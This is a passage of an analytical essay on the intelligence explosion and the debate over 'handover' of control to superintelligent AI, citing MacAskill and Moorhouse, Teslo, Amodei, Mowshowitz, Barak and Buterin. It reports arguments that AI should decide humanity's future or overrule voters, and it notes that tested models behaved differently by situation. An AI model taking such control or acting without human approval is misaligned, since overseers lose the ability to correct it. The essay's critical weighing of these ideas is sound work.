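Gradual disempowerment could happen without an intelligence explosion, but an explosion would also confront people with many other problems very quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. The world's total research effort now grows by less than 5% a year, but the total amount of thinking AI does is growing more than 500 times as fast as the amount people do. Total research effort would therefore start growing much faster once AI does as much research as people.

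MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that everything since 1925 had happened ten times faster. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a course "filled with far more risks".

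If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. The danger comes from what doesn't speed up, such as human thought and the timetables of institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this mismatch to living through the last century at its normal pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. One such timetable requires the US drug regulator to give 15 days' notice before its advisory committees meet, and this may have delayed a Covid vaccine. If technology moved ten times faster, about five months' worth of developments at today's pace would happen during those 15 days.

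Thorstad's doubts about bottlenecks apply here too. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that research would speed up less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, than in mathematics or computer science. But uneven progress could make the problem worse. If AI quickly finds a new way to attack computer systems while repairs still need slow human approval, attackers gain an advantage. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), the published version of the Harvard lecture, describes an early case from October 2026, when AI systems found so many serious flaws in the internet's core infrastructure that some people called the month "Black October". Ball expects emergencies like this to overlap, and governments to make much of their AI policy during them.

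People can sensibly leave a problem to well-motivated superintelligent advisers if nobody needs to solve it before those advisers are available and nothing that happens in the meantime makes it harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why other problems can't wait, and the examples in this table illustrate those reasons.

| Reason to act early | Example |
|---|---|
| The problem arrives before the help does | AI makes a new weapon possible before it can provide a defence |
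| Early decisions set a precedent | The first laws on whether AI systems can have rights |
| The solution takes a long time | Reforming slow-moving institutions |
| People don't yet know who will benefit | An agreement to share power after an intelligence explosion |
| Preparation affects the help itself | Removing rules that needlessly stop governments from using advanced AI |

A small calculation illustrates the case for agreeing early to share power. Suppose one of two countries will end up with 100 units of resources and the other with none, each has an even chance of winning, and each values an amount at its square root. Sharing equally is worth √50, or about 7.1, to each. The gamble is worth only ½ × √100 = 5, so both should agree to share. But once one country knows it will win, it has no selfish reason to agree, because keeping everything is worth 10 to it. A superintelligence that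 arrived at that stage might design a perfect agreement that the winner still wouldn't sign.

Good motives don't help with the early problems if the machines aren't yet capable enough to deal with them. People would have to rely on weaker AI systems and existing institutions.

### Should people hand over control?

If people are too slow to manage an intelligence explosion, a trustworthy superintelligence might manage it for them. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes this as a common hope in San Francisco, where people call it "handover". Humanity would survive, perhaps very comfortably, but AI would decide the direction of the future. Teslo quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would prefer to tell a godlike AI "please arrange the world as you see fit" once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned.

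Teslo objects that most of humanity hasn't consented to handover, and that democracy would mean little if people no longer decided anything important. Teslo also found that some supporters were resigned to handover rather than enthusiastic. One employee of a large AI company didn't want it, but thought that superintelligence was unstoppable and that the only alternative to handover might be death.

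The strongest argument for handing control to AI is that refusing could lead to deaths. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees expect people to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases people should. Supporters argue that once AI can prevent disasters better than any person can, keeping human control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare the handover to letting driverless cars take over when statistics show they are safer.

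The comparison supports handing over particular tasks better than it supports handing over a civilisation. Driverless cars make many separate journeys, so engineers can count the accidents and take a bad model off the road. A permanent handover happens only once, so there are no earlier cases to learn from, and people may be unable to reverse it. Tests of weaker systems would provide some evidence, but the cases of misconduct in testing showed that a model's behaviour can change a great deal with its situation.

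Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting people to surrender their free will to AI. Castro (*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026) reports that Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. Amodei thinks AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, even if that makes decisions less efficient, and that people should supervise AI systems that build new ones. Williams (*Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, 2026) thinks Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements suggest support for handing control to AI. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports doing so. The figure is probably a rough impression, since Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when the essay appeared.

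Amodei's distinction is clear for a single task, but it becomes less clear as the tasks add up. If AI systems advise every minister, write most laws and predict how voters will react, people may still hold every office while understanding very little of what they approve. The result could be much the same as a handover, without anyone having chosen it. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

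Leaders of other companies have also spoken against handover. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said people should not accept it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, goes further and calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but it also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. These two positions are compatible only if somebody sets the limit and OpenAI's competitors respect it too.

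Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that the companies have a real alternative to handover. Every other plan he knows of seems worse or likely to collapse, except not building superintelligence at all. He quotes an OpenAI employee who says it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but organisations that commit more fully to AI have been more successful. If that continues, competition could push companies towards handover whatever their leaders say, as the argument for gradual disempowerment predicts.

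The two sides also disagree about what counts as a bad outcome. Someone who cares only about health, comfort and safety might consider a successful handover excellent. Kulveit and colleagues would consider it an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life fell, because people could no longer direct resources towards their chosen ends. Someone who values self-determination for its own sake could therefore judge the outcome bad even if the superintelligence did nearly everything right.

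### Would a benevolent superintelligence put things right?

Someone who thinks good motivation is enough can reply that all these failures come from machines that are not wise or powerful enough. A superintelligence that truly cared about people would refuse to help with a coup, and it would notice if people were losing influence and find a way to restore it. This reply is serious because such a machine would presumably see problems that human experts miss, but whether it holds depends on when the machine arrives, how many others there are and who decides what it may do.

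To prevent a bad outcome, a superintelligence with good motives must arrive before the damage is permanent. If it appears halfway through a decade that contains a century of progress, people will already have dealt with about 50 years' worth of new technology without it. It might reverse a bad law, but it couldn't bring back people killed by a new weapon, and a group that had already seized power might never let it operate freely. Even after it arrives, people can act on its advice only as fast as they can understand and approve it, unless it acts without their approval.

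The reply also assumes either a single dominant system or many benevolent ones that can work together. With several rival superintelligences, a benevolent one might have to compete with others that devote no resources to protecting people. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, whose proposal Mowshowitz discusses, hopes that aligned systems can stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to stop them from endangering the world, while people use AI monitoring to stay in control. Barak thinks this would fail on the present path and that success would require limiting the rate of progress, but he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce a limit.

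A single system would avoid the competition, but a mistake in its values would affect everyone. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, prefers billions of AI systems working for billions of people to one or two that run everything, and Ramez Naam also wants to spread AI widely. Wide distribution makes it harder for one machine or one ruler to dominate, but it doesn't by itself prevent gradual disempowerment, because a billion obedient assistants could each help their owner replace someone else's work.

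Finally, somebody has to decide that the superintelligence is benevolent and let it act. Alexander's suggestion requires people to be satisfied that it is aligned, but leaves open which people. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raises a related problem with a plan that Alexander wants to keep as an option. Under this plan, the more careful companies would build dangerous AI as early as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful companies catch up. Buterin thinks this amounts to the same thing as an openly domineering plan, because in both a small group decides that it is the good side and should get there first. Even if the group is right about its own intentions, for a while it would have the exclusive access that makes coups easier.

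A benevolent superintelligence might also care about people's right to govern themselves. Suppose it recommends sharing the profits of AI with everyone, and voters reject the plan. If it accepts their decision, many people may end up poor even though its motives are good and its advice was correct. If it overrules them, they may be richer, but they will have lost control over an important decision. To avoid leaving this choice to the machine, people would have to agree on what it may do without their permission before anyone knows whose side it would take.
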